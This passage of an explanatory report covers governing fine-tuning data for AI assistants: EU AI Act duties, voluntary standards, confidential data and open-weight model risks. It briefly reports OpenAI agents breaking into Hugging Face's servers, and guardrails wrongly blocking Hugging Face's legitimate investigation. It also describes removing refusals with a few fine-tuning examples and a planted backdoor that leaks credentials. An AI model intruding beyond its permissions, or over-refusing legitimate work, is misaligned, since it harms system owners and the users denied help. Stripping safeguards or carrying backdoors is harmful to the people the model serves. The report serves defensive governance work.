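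A fair appeal would show the customer the version of the check, the category and some of the flagged lines, and let them request a human review. The error message that Cohen quotes includes a heading for the harmful lines of each type, which is a step toward this. But precise explanations also help attackers, who can remove whatever the filter catches and try again. Not charging for failed jobs is fair to honest customers but makes these attempts cheaper. A provider could reduce the risk by limiting repeated uploads and showing specific lines only after a person has reviewed the case.

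### Binding duties

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for training data, but only for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must meet these requirements. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system that answers questions about kettles would not normally count as high-risk, so Larkfield would have no duties under Article 10.

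For systems that qualify, the provider must manage how it collects, labels and cleans its data. It must know where the data came from, look for gaps, and check for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for its purpose. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which covers fine-tuning data. The provider's technical documentation must also explain how it selected and cleaned the data, so a screening record would be useful evidence.

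The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 10 doesn't mention obedience bias, but it could cover some cases of it, because an assistant trained to accept patients' mistaken beliefs about their medicines could endanger their health. It is uncertain whether regulators would read "bias" this way, since the word more often refers to unequal treatment of groups.

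The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies fine-tune. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

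Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that level. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters *N* multiplied by the number of tokens *D* that the model processes. Suppose Larkfield's 10,000 conversations average 300 tokens and training passes through them three times, for a total of 9 million tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{6\,N\times 9\times 10^{6}}{6\,N\times 15\times 10^{12}}=6\times 10^{-7}$$

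or less than a millionth. To reach a third, Larkfield would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much safety a model loses, however. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a company could do similar damage to a new model with far less compute than the Commission's indicative threshold. The company could still have duties under other rules. For example, a company that adapts a support assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose.

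### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a generative AI profile that applies its wider AI Risk Management Framework to systems such as language models. The framework is voluntary, according to the profile's introduction, which is reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. Among many suggested actions, the profile advises organisations to document how they adapted a pretrained model, including by fine-tuning, and recommends access to the original model for comparison. One of the 12 risks it lists concerns how people and AI systems work together, and includes relying too heavily on a system's output. Obedience bias could contribute to that risk but isn't listed separately.

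The international standards bodies ISO and IEC offer more formal procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Its controls cover the acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers how to measure and manage data quality for machine learning. Larkfield could use these standards to decide who signs off a dataset and how to measure errors, but it would still have to choose to measure obedience.

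Guidance from NVIDIA and Microsoft specifically addresses open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the guidance sorts risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias, with 30 more specific types.

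One of those types is close to obedience bias. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes work on four of the guidance's risk areas, including overreliance. Scale tested whether NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning would point out that a request lacked a necessary fact. The model did so 86% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but only 37% when it didn't. A Larkfield assistant needs the same skill when a customer with three open orders writes "Cancel my order". The test doesn't cover flattery or agreement with false claims, and it examines a model's answers rather than its training data.

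| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Status | Closest match to obedience bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Biases that affect health and safety |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model providers, including some who modify a model | Binding; the Commission's guidelines explain when they apply | Significant changes in capabilities or systemic risk |
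| NIST profile | Any organisation | Voluntary | Over-reliance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 5259 | Organisations that adopt them | Voluntary | Data quality |
| NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance | Businesses using open-weight models | Voluntary | Overreliance |

A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. For example, a supermarket that buys Larkfield's assistant might require the shop to follow ISO/IEC 42001. It could also ask for a conditional compliance rate, which would fill the gap more directly than any of the rules in the table.

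### Confidential and sensitive data

A provider can't look for obedience bias in data it isn't allowed to read. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep its patients' messages confidential, and a bank may not want another company's staff to see its customers' complaints. Automated screening partly solves this problem. Microsoft's evaluation runs in a private workspace for each customer, and the service keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidentiality but leaves little evidence for a later appeal or investigation, so the customer has to keep its own copy of the data and the results.

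An independent auditor could work inside the hospital's systems and send out only counts, reasons and a hash of the dataset. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but no patient's messages would leave those systems. An obedience audit would need clinical reviewers anyway, because they can tell when a patient's request was unsafe.

Fixed harm thresholds are a problem for organisations with good reasons to use disturbing text. A suicide-prevention charity can hardly train an assistant on realistic conversations without mentioning self-harm, but Microsoft doesn't let customers adjust that category. A security company has a similar problem with examples of malicious code. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the guardrails on closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models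 instead.

Larkfield would rarely need exceptions to its harm screen, but the charity would need many. For each group of exceptions, the charity could record the purpose, why safer text wouldn't do, who may see the data and who approved its use. It should also test the trained model more thoroughly on the sensitive subject. Training on careful conversations about self-harm should make the model better at supporting people in danger, but the charity needs to check that it hasn't also made the model more likely to give dangerous instructions.

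The researcher Kawin Ethayarajh says in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* that removing dangerous material from training data could make a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. He was discussing the datasets developers use to build models, but a fine-tuning filter might have the same effect on a smaller scale if it deletes every dangerous request along with the refusal.

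### Openly released models

An organisation can avoid sending confidential data to a provider by training an open-weight model on its own computers. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Cooley, calls this a main advantage but notes that the organisation becomes responsible for security, monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content. Microsoft likewise makes customers who download a model from its catalogue responsible for how they process data with it. No service checks the training file or blocks the finished model, so the organisation has to do both itself.

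A business also has to check the model it starts from. Someone may have altered an open-weight model after its developer published it. Help Net Security reports that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. NVIDIA and Microsoft advise businesses to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the downloaded file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the business should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

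Behavioural tests alone may miss deliberate tampering. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model encountered its trigger while working as a coding assistant, it leaked a project's credentials. A clean fine-tuning dataset would not protect against a backdoor already in the model.

A signature can confirm that a model file came from its publisher, but not what data the model was trained on. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, point out that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data. A business can therefore screen its own 10,000 examples and still know very little about the trillions of words the model had already been trained on.

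Shared tests can supply some of the missing information. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, with evaluations based on the same list of risks and training methods for reducing them. A public safety index, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, also uses the list. A small business could use such results to choose a base model, then run its own tests before and after fine-tuning.

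None of this restrains people who want an unsafe model. The creator of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, and argues that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the resulting risks. In 2024, Stanford HAI recommended that policymakers focus on how people use models and on sharing information about risks, rather than on whether a model is open or closed.

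For businesses that do want a safe assistant, NVIDIA and Microsoft recommend controls outside the model, such as output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight, because retraining may be too slow to counter a new threat. Larkfield, for example, could require a staff member to approve any refund above 50 pounds. A customer who claimed to be the regional manager might still persuade an overly obedient assistant to offer the money, but the assistant couldn't pay it out without that approval.
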